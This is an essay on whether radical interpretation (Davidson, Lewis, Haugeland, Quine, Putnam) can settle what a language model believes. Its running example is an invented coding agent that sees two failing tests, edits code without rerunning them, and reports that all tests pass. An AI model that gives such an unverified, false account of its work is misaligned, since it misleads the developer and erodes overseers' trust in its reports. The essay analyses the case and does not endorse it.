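# Can interpretation settle what an AI model believes?

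## What is it to ascribe a belief by interpretation?

In the philosophy of mind, to interpret a system is to assign meanings, beliefs and desires to it so that its behaviour makes sense. For example, when someone crosses the road to a café, an onlooker assumes that she wants coffee and believes the café is open. People interpret dogs, chess programs and now language models in the same way. Philosophers have argued since the 1960s over whether the evidence about a speaker ever determines a single correct interpretation, and the philosopher John Haugeland doubted that anyone could define "making sense" exactly. With language models, there is also the practical question of whether a good interpretation of a model justifies any claim about what is inside it.

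Suppose a developer asks a coding agent, an AI system that can edit files and run commands, to fix a bug in how a program handles dates. The agent runs the project's 214 automatic tests, and the output shows two failures. It changes some lines in the date code but does not run the tests again. Then it writes to the developer, "I fixed the bug and all tests pass." The developer runs the tests, and the same two fail. Did the agent believe its report?

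Several answers fit. The agent may have believed that its change had fixed both failures, in which case it made a careless mistake. It may have doubted that and wanted the task to be over. It may have meant something weaker by "all tests pass", such as that it had dealt with the tests. Or it may have written the sentence because messages of this kind usually end that way, without expressing any belief.

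Belief is a propositional attitude, a state such as believing or wanting that has a proposition as its object. A proposition is what a sentence expresses and can be true or false. In this case, the proposition is that all the tests pass. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, starts from the standard view that propositions consist of concepts, such as "test" or "bridge", which can recur in many beliefs. Knowing which concepts are active in a system is not enough to establish what it believes. Chalmers points out that if "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing *kill humans* or *don't kill humans*. Knowing the proposition is not enough either, because an agent can believe that a test fails, want it to fail (programmers often write a test that should fail until they fix a bug), or suppose that it fails to work out what would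 follow. Belief also comes in degrees, called credences when expressed as probabilities between 0 and 1. An agent with credence 0.6 that the tests pass can write the same report as one with credence 0.99.

### Davidson's procedure

In his 1973 essay "Radical Interpretation", Donald Davidson asked how anyone could interpret a speaker without already knowing anything about what the speaker means, believes or wants. He was adapting a thought experiment by his mentor W. V. Quine, who had argued that rival translations of an unknown language could fit all the evidence.

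The interpreter begins by noting which sentences a speaker holds true, and when. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, a speaker holds "Es regnet" true at a moment when it is raining nearby. The interpreter gathers more observations like this until it is clear that the speaker holds the sentence true when it is raining nearby and not otherwise.

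That regularity alone does not settle what the sentence means, because the speaker might mean that the sun is shining and be wrong every time. So the interpreter applies the principle of charity, the rule that an interpretation should make the system being interpreted mostly right and reasonable. If the speaker is mostly right about the weather in plain view, then whatever regularly prompts the speaker to accept the sentence also makes it true. The interpreter therefore hypothesizes that "Es regnet" is true, when this speaker utters it, if and only if it is raining nearby.

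A list of such hypotheses would never end, because a language has indefinitely many sentences. The interpreter therefore next splits sentences into recurring parts and looks for a finite set of rules that gives a truth condition for every sentence, including ones nobody has uttered yet. Davidson took this format from the logician Alfred Tarski. One rule says that "Schnee" refers to snow, another that "ist weiss" applies to white things, and together they entail that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. This step also rules out bad theories. Because snow is white and grass is green, it is correct to say that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if grass is green. But a theory that entails this must connect "Schnee" to grass somewhere, and, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* notes, it then has difficulty explaining why speakers point at snow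 and say "Das ist Schnee!"

An interpreter who has a theory of meaning can use it to work out what a speaker believes. A speaker who holds "Es regnet" true, when the sentence means that it is raining, believes that it is raining. Some of the beliefs will look strange, and the interpreter then has to decide whether to adjust the theory of meaning or accept that the speaker made an understandable mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* describes the interpreter going back and forth between the theory of meaning and the beliefs until the two reach some sort of equilibrium. It also says that nobody can state the principle of charity with complete precision.

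An interpreter cannot settle the meanings first and the beliefs afterwards, because the evidence mixes them. A speaker accepts a sentence partly because of what it means and partly because of what the speaker thinks the world is like; Davidson called holding a sentence true a "vector of two forces". His follow-up essay *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) concludes that, since the interpreter cannot start out with detailed knowledge of the speaker's beliefs, one theory has to deliver the meanings and at least some of the beliefs together.

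Davidson's example is a speaker who calls emeralds "blue". One interpreter can take the speaker to mean green by "blue", and so ascribe a true belief about emeralds. Another can take "blue" to mean blue and ascribe a false belief. Both interpretations fit the utterance, because a change in the meaning makes up for a change in the belief. The coding agent's report can also be interpreted in more than one way. If "all tests pass" means what the developer took it to mean, the agent either had a false belief or misreported. If it means only "I have dealt with the tests", the agent may have believed what it said.

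The agent raises a further difficulty that the example of the man in the rain doesn't show. Davidson lets the interpreter identify which sentences a speaker holds true. The developer understands the sentence the agent wrote but doesn't know whether the agent held it true. An agent can produce a sentence without holding it true, so the interpreter needs evidence from outside the sentence to tell whether it does.

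### Lewis and the facts about Karl

Lewis (1974) widened the problem in *Radical Interpretation*. He imagines coming to know a man called Karl from only the physical facts about him. These include how Karl moves, what light and sound reach him, the state of every particle in his body, his whole physical history and what would have happened had things gone differently. The task is to "solve for the rest": Karl's beliefs and desires, as expressed both in the interpreter's language and in Karl's, and the meanings of Karl's sentences.

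No real interpreter knows all of P, but that doesn't matter to Lewis, because he is asking how the physical facts determine the mental facts, not how anybody could discover what the mental facts are. He assumes that two Karls exactly alike in P could not differ in what they believe, want or mean.

Six principles, all of them systematised common sense according to Lewis, link P to the rest:

- Charity: Karl should come out believing roughly what the interpreter would have believed given Karl's evidence and training, and likewise for desires.
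- Rationalization: Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what his body does. In the terms of decision theory, the act he performs should have the highest expected utility, the value of the possible outcomes weighted by his credences.
- Truthfulness: Karl and his conversation partners should want to utter a sentence only when it is true, and expect the same of each other.
- Generativity: the meanings of Karl's sentences should follow from finitely many rules, preferably simple ones.
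- Manifestation: what Karl is disposed to say should normally express what he believes, unless he has some special reason for deception or secrecy.
- Triangle: Karl's beliefs and desires should be the same whichever of the two languages expresses them.

Lewis treats Davidson's problem as one part of this larger one, and suspects that it has no determinate answer on its own. He objects that Davidson's method relies too much on speech and too little on other behaviour. Lewis prefers to work out Karl's beliefs and desires first, from Karl's evidence and all his behaviour, treating speech as just one kind of behaviour, and then to work out what his words mean.

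For the coding agent this is clearly the better order, because it uses what the agent did as well as what it wrote. But the principles then support different conclusions. Manifestation favours taking the report at face value. Charity counts against this, because an engineer who had seen two failures and made an untested change would not have been sure that all 214 tests passed. Under Rationalization, an agent that cared about accuracy and had doubts would have run the suite again, so the missing second run is a sign that the agent either was confident or did not care much about accuracy. Manifestation also has an exception for deception, but whether it applies depends on what the agent wanted, which is one of the things the interpreter is trying to find out.

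Lewis (1983) later called this statement of the problem "unduly individualistic" in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, saying that it would be the right question if Karl were a unique being.

### From Karl to a neural network

A language model is a large neural network that developers train mostly to predict the next word of human-written text. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) describes how developers often train it further on human feedback. The model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed in ordinary use. Its activations are the numbers it computes internally while processing an input, so they change with the input. Its context window is the text it can take into account at one time: the instructions, the conversation so far and, for a coding agent, the files it has opened and the output of the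 commands it has run. The network uses the weights and the text in the window to compute a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. A program picks one, adds it to the text, and the process repeats. In the invented case, the line reporting two failures was still in the context window when the agent wrote its message. The information was therefore available to the model, but this does not show that the model used it.

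Chalmers proposes a version of Lewis's problem for systems of this kind and calls it computational interpretation. The interpreter starts with the network's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, together with the relevant facts about its surroundings, and has to work out the system's propositional attitudes from them. Chalmers suggests that standing beliefs, like a person's belief while asleep that Paris is the capital of France, would be in the network's weights, and that judgments active at the moment would be in its activations.

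A developer with access to a model can record nearly everything the network computes, whereas nobody will ever have the full physical facts about Karl. Chalmers therefore sets a practical goal, a "thought log" that lists a system's attitudes as they come and go. A chess program's log might show the goal of winning, then a judgment with credence 0.8 that a certain queen move wins, then the goal of making the move. A log for the coding agent would settle the developer's question. But producing one from the recorded numbers requires a theory of which computational facts make a state a belief that the tests pass, rather than a goal or a repetition of the task description. Philosophers call this kind of theory psychosemantics, and Chalmers grants that no complete one exists. Most candidates appeal to the information a state carries, how the system uses the state, or both.

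### Three claims about one model

What the developer may conclude depends on what a belief is. Interpretationism is the view that to have a belief is to be best interpreted as having it. As Lederman and Mahowald stress, this view doesn't require the belief to correspond to any particular state inside the system, because the pattern in the system's behaviour as a whole is enough.

Representationalism is the view that to have a belief is to have an internal state that carries the belief's content and plays the right causal role. On this view, a system could act in every respect as if it had a belief and still lack it, if no state inside it had that content and played that role.

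Philosophers still disagree about which is right. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes an estimate that most contemporary philosophers of mind probably accept some form of representationalism.

Three claims about the coding agent are therefore worth keeping apart:

1. The model behaves as if the tests pass.
2. The model believes that the tests pass.
3. The model has an internal state whose content is that the tests pass.

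The session log supports the first claim, at least for this episode, because it shows that the agent reported success and stopped working. For an interpretationist, enough behaviour of that kind, across a wide enough range of situations, is all it takes for the second claim to be true. If the agent refused to release the code when a release depended on the tests, that would count heavily against the belief. A representationalist also requires the third claim, but even that is not enough, because a state with the right content might be a supposition or a record of what the developer hoped to hear.

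In some systems, it is easy to compare the goals and beliefs we ascribe from behaviour with what the system stores. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss the characters in Smallville, a simulated town in which a program stores each character's observations and plans as English sentences in a file and feeds the important ones to a language model. One character had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, and went round inviting the residents and asking what activities they would like. This behaviour is hard to explain without that goal, which is also written in the file. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini take such stored sentences to be the best candidates for the characters' beliefs and desires. The language model itself has no such file. Its context window is just as readable, but the model has only been shown much of that text and may not believe it.

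### Underdetermination, indeterminacy and vagueness

Two interpretations of the agent may both look good because the available evidence does not settle which of them is right. This is called underdetermination. For example, a developer who sees only the final message cannot tell whether the agent was careless or indifferent. The session log, repeated trials or the agent's activations might help.

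Indeterminacy means that no fact settles the matter, so more evidence would not help. The linguist Noam Chomsky objected to Quine that translation is underdetermined by evidence only in the way any scientific theory is. Quine answered that Chomsky had missed the distinction, because in his view even the whole truth about nature would not decide between rival translations. Lewis accepts a milder indeterminacy, which arises when no interpretation satisfies all the principles perfectly and several compromises are reasonable. The confused desires of a compulsive thief might be one example, and the coding agent could be another. If Charity and Manifestation still conflicted once every fact about the network was known, and nothing made one compromise better than the other, there would be no further truth about whether the agent believed its report.

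Vagueness of content is less dramatic. Suppose the right interpretation indisputably ascribes to an agent the belief that the code basically works, and 212 of 214 tests pass. There may be no sharp answer to whether that belief is true, even though it is clear which belief to ascribe. The word "believes" is also vague. An agent whose credence that the tests pass is exactly 0.7 is a borderline case of believing that they do. Chalmers cites Patricia and Paul Churchland's complaint that belief and desire are crude terms that inherit the vagueness of ordinary language.

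## Can "making sense" be defined exactly?

If someone could define "making sense" exactly, the developer could check each explanation of the coding agent's report against the definition and keep the one that passed. Haugeland (1981), in *Semantic engines*, an introduction to the ideas behind cognitive science, doubted that anyone could write such a definition. At the time, AI programs mostly manipulated symbols by explicit rules, which applied to the symbols' shapes regardless of their meanings. Somebody had to assign the meanings, and Haugeland asked what makes one assignment better than another.

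### A machine that prints arithmetic

In his example, someone finds a machine that prints strings made from fifteen familiar symbols: the ten digits and the signs +, −, ×, ÷ and =. One of the strings is =5=1÷. With the usual meanings, this is gibberish, which Haugeland calls "arithmetic salad". But if "=" stands for nine, "5" for "divided by", "1" for "equals" and "÷" for eight, the string reads 9 ÷ 9 = 8, which has the form of an equation but is false. If instead "=" stands for one, "5" for "plus", "1" for "equals" and "÷" for two, the string reads 1 + 1 = 2.

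The same two schemes, extended to all fifteen symbols, give these readings of some of the machine's other outputs:

| Output | Scheme that yields falsehoods | Scheme that yields truths |
|---|---|---|
| =5=1÷ | 9 ÷ 9 = 8 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| 71÷92× | 1 = 83 + 7 | 9 = 27 ÷ 3 |
| =÷3−1−8 | 98 − 6 = 62 | 12 × 4 = 48 |
| 84−1×5= | 2 × 6 = 7 ÷ 9 | 8 − 4 = 3 + 1 |

There are 15!, or about 1.3 trillion, ways to assign the fifteen meanings to the fifteen symbols. A true reading of a single string means little, because about three billion of these schemes make =5=1÷ true. Under one of them, the string means 0 = 0 × 7. Schemes that make one output after another true are rare.

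Haugeland gives several reasons for preferring a scheme that yields truths. Nothing in the symbols themselves favours any particular meanings, so the right scheme has to stand out in some other way, and yielding truths makes it stand out. Such a scheme also supports predictions. Suppose the machine has printed 7401 and has one more symbol to print. Under the scheme that yields truths, this translates to "9 − 6 =", so the next symbol should be the one for three, which is "×". Under the other scheme, it translates to "1 × 4 =", which doesn't help predict the next symbol, because that scheme's equations come out false at random. The most important reason for Haugeland is that interpreting something means making sense of it, and constant falsehood makes no sense. An occasional false equation could be a slip, but if every equation is wildly false, there is no longer any reason to think the symbols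 are about numbers.

### When truth is not enough

Truth is a sufficient test for equations but not for conversation, because questions, commands and jokes are neither true nor false, and a true statement can still be pointless, rude or off the subject. Outside logic and mathematics, Haugeland therefore uses the vaguer test of whether the outputs consistently make reasonable sense given the system's earlier inputs and its other outputs. One of the rough conditions for this is that simple, uncontroversial statements are true.

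One of these is rationality. A system should draw the obvious consequences of what it already accepts, form smaller goals that serve its larger ones, solve simple problems and tend to get rid of contradictions. This counts against interpreting the coding agent as having believed both that two tests still failed and that all of them passed.

The system also needs reliable links to the world, through parts Haugeland calls transducers. Some turn physical events into symbols, as sense organs do, and others turn symbols into physical action, as muscles do. If a machine produces a certain symbol whenever a rabbit runs past, an interpretation that reads the symbol as a report of a flaming giraffe is probably wrong. If a symbol means a decision to do something, the machine should then do it. The coding agent does well by this standard, because it issued commands that look like decisions to edit the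 date code, and the date code changed.

For systems that converse, Haugeland adds a condition from the philosopher Paul Grice, that speakers should cooperate with each other. A system asked for the capital of Illinois could sensibly reply "Springfield" or "I don't know". Even the wrong answer "Chicago" would make more sense than an irrelevant truth of arithmetic. The agent's report was false, but it was cooperative in this way because it was about what the developer had asked for.

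Finally, many speech acts have preconditions, which J. L. Austin called felicity conditions. People cannot properly propose marriage to their own spouse, give orders without authority or offer to sell Mars. It seems reasonable to add that someone who reports a test result should have seen it, but the agent had seen no result for the code it had changed.

A system can violate any of these conditions now and then and merely look foolish or dishonest. Haugeland rejects the interpretation only when the system violates them wholesale, and he doesn't say how much is too much. He knew of no satisfactory account of making sense, and thought it questionable "whether a precise, explicit definition is even possible". Good rules in logic preserve truth, and he jokingly suggests that good rules for conversation might have to preserve "nonasininity". He had no proof that a definition was impossible, but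 his conditions are some evidence that it is, since they concern quite different things and several come in degrees. He also thought philosophers had said very little about what makes a long conversation or a plot coherent.

### Charity, humanity and Lewis's principles

Davidson's answer is closest to the arithmetic case. Lewis quotes him as wanting a theory that finds the speaker "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good", judged by the interpreter's own standards. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides his principle of charity into coherence, meaning that the speaker's beliefs agree with each other, and correspondence, meaning that they agree with the world.

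Truth and consistency can conflict. Suppose one interpretation of the coding agent ascribes two consistent but false beliefs, that its change fixed both failures and that all tests pass. Another ascribes the true belief that two tests still fail, but also the contradictory belief that all tests pass. Davidson's formula doesn't fix how much truth is worth giving up for consistency. An interpreter also can't just count true beliefs, because anyone who believes that the project has 214 tests also believes that it has more than 10, more than 11 and so on. The interpreter therefore has to decide which beliefs matter more than others.

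Philosophers disagree about what the principle of charity is. In *Charity, Self Interpretation, and Belief*, Jackman (2003) defends a version of N. L. Wilson's principle and argues that it differs significantly from the better-known versions of Quine and Davidson.

Richard Grandy proposed a rival rule, the principle of humanity, in *Reference, meaning, and belief* (1973). According to Wikipedia's *Richard Grandy*, the principle tells an interpreter to assume that a speaker's beliefs and desires are connected to each other and to reality, and to ascribe the ones the interpreter would expect to have in the speaker's circumstances. Suppose the developer had already fixed the bug in a second copy of the project, which the agent never opened, and all the tests pass there. An interpreter who cared only about truth could take "all tests pass" to be about the second copy, which would make the report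 true. The principle of humanity rules this out, because a person in the agent's position would have had no reason to talk about a copy they had never seen. The interpreter does better to ascribe an understandable false belief about the copy the agent was working on.

Defenders of Davidson reply that his mature principle already allows for understandable mistakes. Still, the attitudes someone ought to have differ from those an interpreter would have in their place, and Daniel Dennett later used this difference to sort theories of interpretation into two camps. For example, a gambler who has just seen red come up five times at roulette bets heavily on black. On a strict standard of what he ought to believe, it is odd to ascribe to him the belief that black is due, but an interpreter who has felt the same temptation will ascribe it at once. The principle of humanity, however, requires interpreters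 to decide which of their own traits, such as their training in statistics or their dislike of gambling, to keep when they imagine being someone else.

Lewis's six principles are the most detailed proposal of the three, and Stalnaker, in *Lewis on Intentionality*, calls his strategy the most explicit and well-developed of its kind that he knows. Each of the principles leaves something to judgement:

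| Principle | What it leaves to judgement |
|---|---|
| Charity | Which errors Karl's evidence and training excuse |
| Rationalization | Which alternative acts to compare with the one he chose |
| Truthfulness | How many lies and jokes a habit of speaking truly can survive |
| Generativity | What counts as a simple and uniform set of rules for meanings |
| Manifestation | When his speech is normal, and what is a special reason to deceive |
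| Triangle | How closely sentences in the two languages must match to express the same belief |

Lewis tried hard to make Charity exact. His improved version requires a single method of learning from evidence that would lead roughly to our beliefs if it started from our evidence, and roughly to Karl's if it started from his. It also requires a single set of basic values that yields roughly our desires when combined with our beliefs, and roughly Karl's when combined with his. Lewis insists on "roughly" because upbringing can change the method and the values themselves. For example, Karl may or may not have learned to distrust hasty generalisations, or to like raw eel. Common sense has no exact theory of these effects, so Lewis advises leaving them out of the principle and not applying it too strictly.

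He is more hopeful than Haugeland about a definition. In his view, everyday platitudes about people implicitly define belief, desire and meaning, and he would like to claim that philosophers can make those definitions explicit. Something is a person's system of beliefs, desires and meanings if and only if it "more or less conforms" to the principles. This definition is inexact, mostly because "more or less" is vague.

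To see how much this matters, suppose two interpretations of the coding agent receive scores between 0 and 1 on two of the principles. The numbers are invented. The "careless" interpretation, on which the agent believed its report, scores 0.4 on Charity and 0.9 on Manifestation. The "indifferent" interpretation, on which it had doubts and wanted to finish, scores 0.9 on Charity and 0.5 on Manifestation. If Charity has weight *w* and Manifestation has the remaining weight, 1 − *w*, then the totals are:

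- careless: 0.4*w* + 0.9(1 − *w*) = 0.9 − 0.5*w*
- indifferent: 0.9*w* + 0.5(1 − *w*) = 0.5 + 0.4*w*

These are equal when *w* is 4/9, or about 0.44. The agent counts as indifferent if Charity gets more weight than that, and as careless if it gets less. Lewis gives no weights or scoring method. He says only that an interpreter should balance the principles as well as possible.

He also admits that the list may be missing important principles. He suspects that Manifestation should have a counterpart for desires, but he doesn't see how to state it. If someone proved that two different interpretations of Karl could satisfy every known principle perfectly, Lewis would conclude that a principle was missing. (He makes an exception for how a theory divides sentences into meaningful parts.) That conclusion may be right, but it means that his idea of a correct interpretation goes beyond the principles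 he has written down.

### Can rationality be codified?

There may be a deeper reason why nobody has supplied the weights. Davidson held that an ideal of rationality governs every ascription of beliefs and desires, and that interpreters have to keep revising what they ascribe according to how well the whole picture fits together. William Child, who defends a view of this kind in *Causality, Interpretation and the Mind* (1994), argues that rationality is uncodifiable, meaning that no finite set of rules fixes what it is rational to think or do in every situation. If he is right, no one can define "making sense" exactly either, because being rational is a large part of making sense.

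For example, the rule "engineers should not report that tests pass unless they have run them since their last change" seems to capture what the coding agent did wrong. But an engineer who has only corrected a spelling mistake in a comment can reasonably ignore it. So can one whose tests take nine hours, if a colleague needs a best guess in five minutes and knows that it is a guess. We could add both exceptions to the rule, but the longer rule would have exceptions of its own, because how much any one consideration matters depends on what else the person believes and wants. To notice those exceptions, we would rely on a sense of what is reasonable that is not in the rule.

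One reply is that finding exceptions to every short rule does not prove that a very long one would fail. Logic and decision theory already make parts of rationality exact. Lewis regards decision theory as the core of common sense about people, "dissected out and elegantly systematized". It is incomplete, since it covers how to act on one's credences but not which credences the evidence supports. Still, human brains are finite, so how people judge what is reasonable presumably has a finite description, even if it is far too long for anyone to read. A neural network that agreed with competent interpreters in nearly every case would be such a description.

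Child could fairly reply that a network like that would capture how people judge, including their mistakes, whereas the ideal is supposed to tell us which judgements are mistakes. Haugeland's discussion of chess helps explain the difference. No feasible procedure finds the best move in most positions, so chess programs rely on rules of thumb, and a program can follow those rules perfectly and still lose. But checkmate is exactly defined, so we know what the rules of thumb are for and can measure how well they work. Ordinary conversation has no equivalent of checkmate. An interpreter, human or artificial, could follow exact rules and usually do well, but there would be no exact standard for judging when the rules had failed.

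The argument makes it unlikely that anyone will write down a usable definition of "making sense", but it doesn't prove that no finite definition exists. The difference hardly matters to the developer, because a definition that nobody can find or read would not help to interpret the agent.

### Does a determinate answer need a definition?

There may still be a right answer about what the agent believed. People can recognise a face or a grammatical sentence without being able to define either. Haugeland's later paper "Pattern and Being" (1993) discusses this kind of recognition. In *Reading for Feburary*, an online discussion of the paper, one reader says Haugeland ties a pattern's existence to the standards that anything must meet to count as that pattern. The reader compares these standards to Davidson's ideal of rationality. People can learn to apply a standard without being able to state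 it.

An interpretation can be clearly the best even when "best" has no exact definition. If the "careless" interpretation had scored higher than the "indifferent" one on both principles, it would have been the better one whatever the weights were. Most everyday interpretation is like this. No sensible way of balancing Haugeland's conditions would favour the flaming giraffe over the rabbit, or 9 ÷ 9 = 8 over 1 + 1 = 2.

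A problem arises when competent interpreters disagree. Suppose two experienced engineers read the coding agent's whole log, and one concludes that the agent was careless and the other that it was indifferent. They could settle a dispute about whose face was in a photograph by asking the person, or one about whether the tests pass by running them. More trials of the agent might settle this dispute too. But suppose both engineers have all the evidence, have weighed it sensibly, and still disagree. A representationalist can say that one of them is wrong, because the agent either had the right internal state or did not. An interpretationist has nothing further to appeal to, and should accept that there is no fact about which engineer is right.

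Disagreement is also more likely when the system is unlike us. To apply Lewis's Charity, we consider what we would have believed in Karl's place. We have a fair idea of what another person's place is like, but it is not clear what to imagine for a language model. We might imagine a human engineer with the same log, who would surely have had doubts. Or we might count the model's training as part of its place, as Lewis says we should with Karl, and imagine something that has learned to continue text and has read many cheerful messages about fixed bugs. It is much harder to say what we would have believed in that case, or whether we would have believed anything.

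Haugeland thought there was no neutral standard. In *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea* (1985), he suspected that "human chauvinism" is built into our concept of intelligence, and that if we escaped it "we wouldn't know what we were talking about". The AI pioneer John McCarthy copied the passage into his notes for *Review of John Haugland's Artificial Intelligence* (1987). His main complaint was that the book treated AI as a study of how people think. He thought the field was about how machines can achieve goals with limited information and computing power. Success at a goal is often much easier to define than making sense. For the date bug, the developer can define success exactly, as all 214 tests passing, and can count how often the agent's reports are true. But counting the false reports does not show which of them the agent believed.

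## Could two conflicting interpretations both fit all the evidence?

More evidence might show whether the coding agent was careless or indifferent. But some philosophers, most famously Quine, have argued that two conflicting interpretations can both fit all the evidence anyone could collect.

### Rabbits and rabbit stages

In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) imagines a linguist among people whose language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past and someone says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "There's a rabbit", and tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" in many situations and noting when people agree. If they agree in just the situations where English speakers would agree to "Rabbit?", the linguist has a good translation of the sentence. Quine accepts this step as an ordinary hypothesis that observation could show to be wrong.

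The linguist runs into trouble when asking which things the word "gavagai" applies to. It could apply to rabbits, to rabbit stages, which are brief slices of a rabbit's life, or to undetached rabbit parts, such as an ear still on the animal. Wherever there is a rabbit, there is also a rabbit stage and an undetached rabbit part, so people would agree to "Gavagai?" in the same situations whichever of these the word applied to. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a stage of it and a part of it.

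The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as the one that ran past five minutes ago. But that requires knowing which local phrase means "is the same as", and a translator can adjust the translation of that phrase to suit the translation of "gavagai":

| | Manual A | Manual B |
|---|---|---|
| "gavagai" | rabbit | rabbit stage |
| The local phrase for comparing | is the same as | is a stage of the same animal as |
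| The linguist's question | Is this rabbit the same as that one? | Is this rabbit stage a stage of the same animal as that one? |
| Answer if one rabbit ran past twice | Yes | Yes |
| Answer if there were two rabbits | No | No |

Quine thinks a linguist can identify some words from how people respond to sentences. The word for "not", for example, turns short sentences that people accept into ones they reject, and vice versa. But he thinks most guesses about individual words go beyond anything implied by people's dispositions to speak.

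Quine therefore holds that the choice between "rabbit" and "rabbit stage" is indeterminate, with no "objective matter to be right or wrong about". *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013) quotes a later passage in which he says that whether two expressions are alike in meaning "has no determinate answer, known or unknown", except insofar as people's dispositions to speak settle it.

Quine argues that someone fluent in both languages could not settle which manual is right, because a second bilingual could link the two languages differently and still speak each of them exactly as the first does. The two would differ only when asked to translate. He is willing to grant that each bilingual's links are somewhere in the nerves. If we found them, we could learn from them how that person translates, but not that the other person translates wrongly.

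Quine also makes the stronger claim that two manuals could fit all the evidence and yet translate the same sentence into two English sentences, one true and the other false. He gives no example, explaining that this would require doing the whole translation twice. He relies instead on the fact that we can check only a few kinds of sentence directly against what is happening nearby, and these don't include sentences like "Neutrinos lack mass". This argument is weaker than the one about rabbits, because it shows that the evidence leaves room for a rival manual but not that anyone could write one.

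### Putnam's permutation argument

Hilary Putnam showed how to construct a rival interpretation of a whole language in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). The construction has four steps:

1. Start with the usual interpretation, on which each name refers to a thing and each predicate, such as "is a cat", applies to a set of things.
2. Give every object in the world a partner, in such a way that each object is the partner of exactly one object. Mathematicians call this a permutation.
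3. Let each name refer to the partner of the thing it used to refer to.
4. Let each predicate apply to the partners of the things it used to apply to, and treat relations such as "is on" in the same way.

Suppose the world contains only a cat called Nana, a mat and a cherry, and Nana is on the mat. A second interpretation changes what every word applies to, replacing Nana with the cherry, the cherry with the mat and the mat with Nana. The name "Nana" now refers to the cherry, and "is a cat" applies only to the cherry, so "Nana is a cat" is still true. "Nana is a mat" is still false, because "is a mat" now applies only to the cat. "Nana is on the mat" is still true, because "the mat" now refers to the cat, and "is on" now relates the cherry to the cat.

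The new interpretation gives every sentence the same truth value as the usual one. On the usual interpretation, "*a* is F" is true if the thing *a* is in the set F. On the new one, it is true if *a*'s partner is in the set of partners of F's members. No two things share a partner, so either both conditions hold or neither does. Longer sentences also keep their truth values, because "not" and "and" depend only on the truth values of the sentences they apply to, and "every" and "some" still range over the same objects.

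One might object that an interpretation should also get right when a sentence *would* be true. Putnam extended the argument to cover this, by letting what a word refers to vary with the situation:

| Situation | "cat" refers to | "mat" refers to |
|---|---|---|
| A cat is on a mat, and a cherry is on a tree | cherries | trees |
| A cat is on a mat, and no cherry is on a tree | cats | mats |
| No cat is on a mat | cherries | quarks |

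Under the new interpretation, "A cat is on a mat" is true in the first situation because a cherry is on a tree, and true in the second because a cat is on a mat. It is false in the third because no cherry is on a quark. The sentence is therefore true in the same possible situations under both interpretations. Even an interpreter who knew whether a speaker would accept it in every possible situation could not tell the two interpretations apart.

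According to PhilPapers' *The Model-Theoretic Argument*, Putnam wanted to challenge metaphysical realism, the view that even a theory that passed every possible test might be false. He did not accept radical indeterminacy himself or conclude that "cat" might refer to cherries.

The obvious reply is that "cat" refers to cats because cats, and not cherries, cause people to use the word. Putnam answered that this is just one more sentence to interpret, and that a permutation can change what "cause" refers to along with everything else. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, objects that this misunderstands the proposal, which requires a correct interpretation to respect the causal connection itself, not just make a sentence about causes true. Lewis seems right, because whether cats cause someone to say "cat" doesn't depend on how anybody interprets "cause". But causes don't help much with Quine's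 example, since a rabbit can't affect anyone's eyes unless a stage of it and some of its parts do so too.

### A device that adds or multiplies

The problem is easier to see with numbers, because we can work out every consequence of a change in interpretation. Suppose a device prints equations such as 1 # 2 = 3. On one interpretation, the numerals stand for their usual numbers and # means addition. On another, each numeral *k* stands for 2 to the power *k*, and # means multiplication.

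| Output | Addition | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 # 2 = 3 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 2 × 4 = 8 |
| 0 # 5 = 5 | 0 + 5 = 5 | 1 × 32 = 32 |
| 3 # 4 = 7 | 3 + 4 = 7 | 8 × 16 = 128 |
| 2 # 2 = 5 (a misprint) | 2 + 2 = 5 | 4 × 4 = 32 |

The first three outputs are true on both interpretations and the misprint is false on both. The two interpretations will always agree in this way, because 2*ᵃ* × 2*ᵇ* = 2*ᵃ*⁺*ᵇ*. We therefore can't choose between them by preferring the scheme that yields truths, as Haugeland does. Powers of other numbers, such as 3 or 10, would work just as well, so there are infinitely many interpretations of this kind.

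The multiplying interpretation can still fit if the device prints other kinds of statements. If it also prints that 4 is even, "is even" can mean "is a power of four". The interpretation can also still fit if the device is connected to the world. Suppose it has a tray and prints "coins: 3" when there are three coins in it. On the multiplying interpretation, "3" means eight, so the output would be false if "coins" meant the number of coins. But "coins" can mean the number of possible selections from the tray, and three coins allow eight selections, counting none and all of them. This also works when the device pools two trays. One coin gives two selections and two coins give four, and the three coins together give 2 × 4 = 8.

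The device could be multiplying even if it looks like it's adding. A slide rule works by adding lengths, and engineers used slide rules for centuries to multiply. The scales place each number at a distance proportional to its logarithm, so adding two distances multiplies the numbers. The marks, and what users do with the answers, determine what a slide rule computes. An interpreter can rely on such facts only if somebody has already given the symbols a use, and nobody has done that for most of the numbers inside a neural network.

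### Celsius and Fahrenheit

Davidson accepted that different interpretations could fit the evidence equally well, and did not think this was alarming. He compared them to temperature scales. A room at 20 degrees Celsius is also at 68 degrees Fahrenheit, and both readings are correct. The facts about temperature are the ones that hold on both scales. Suppose a room warms from 10 °C to 20 °C in the morning and to 25 °C in the afternoon. The morning's rise is twice the afternoon's on both scales, since in Fahrenheit the rises are 18 and 9 degrees. But the morning reading doubles only in Celsius. In Fahrenheit it goes from 50 to 68, so neither scale shows that the room became "twice as hot". In the same way, on Davidson's view, the facts about what a speaker means are the ones on which all the good interpretations agree.

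Quine had considered a similar idea, that two translation manuals which fit all the same verbal behaviour are equivalent as wholes and only seem to conflict when we compare single sentences out of context. He called this "fair enough, apart from its glibness on the topic of meaning".

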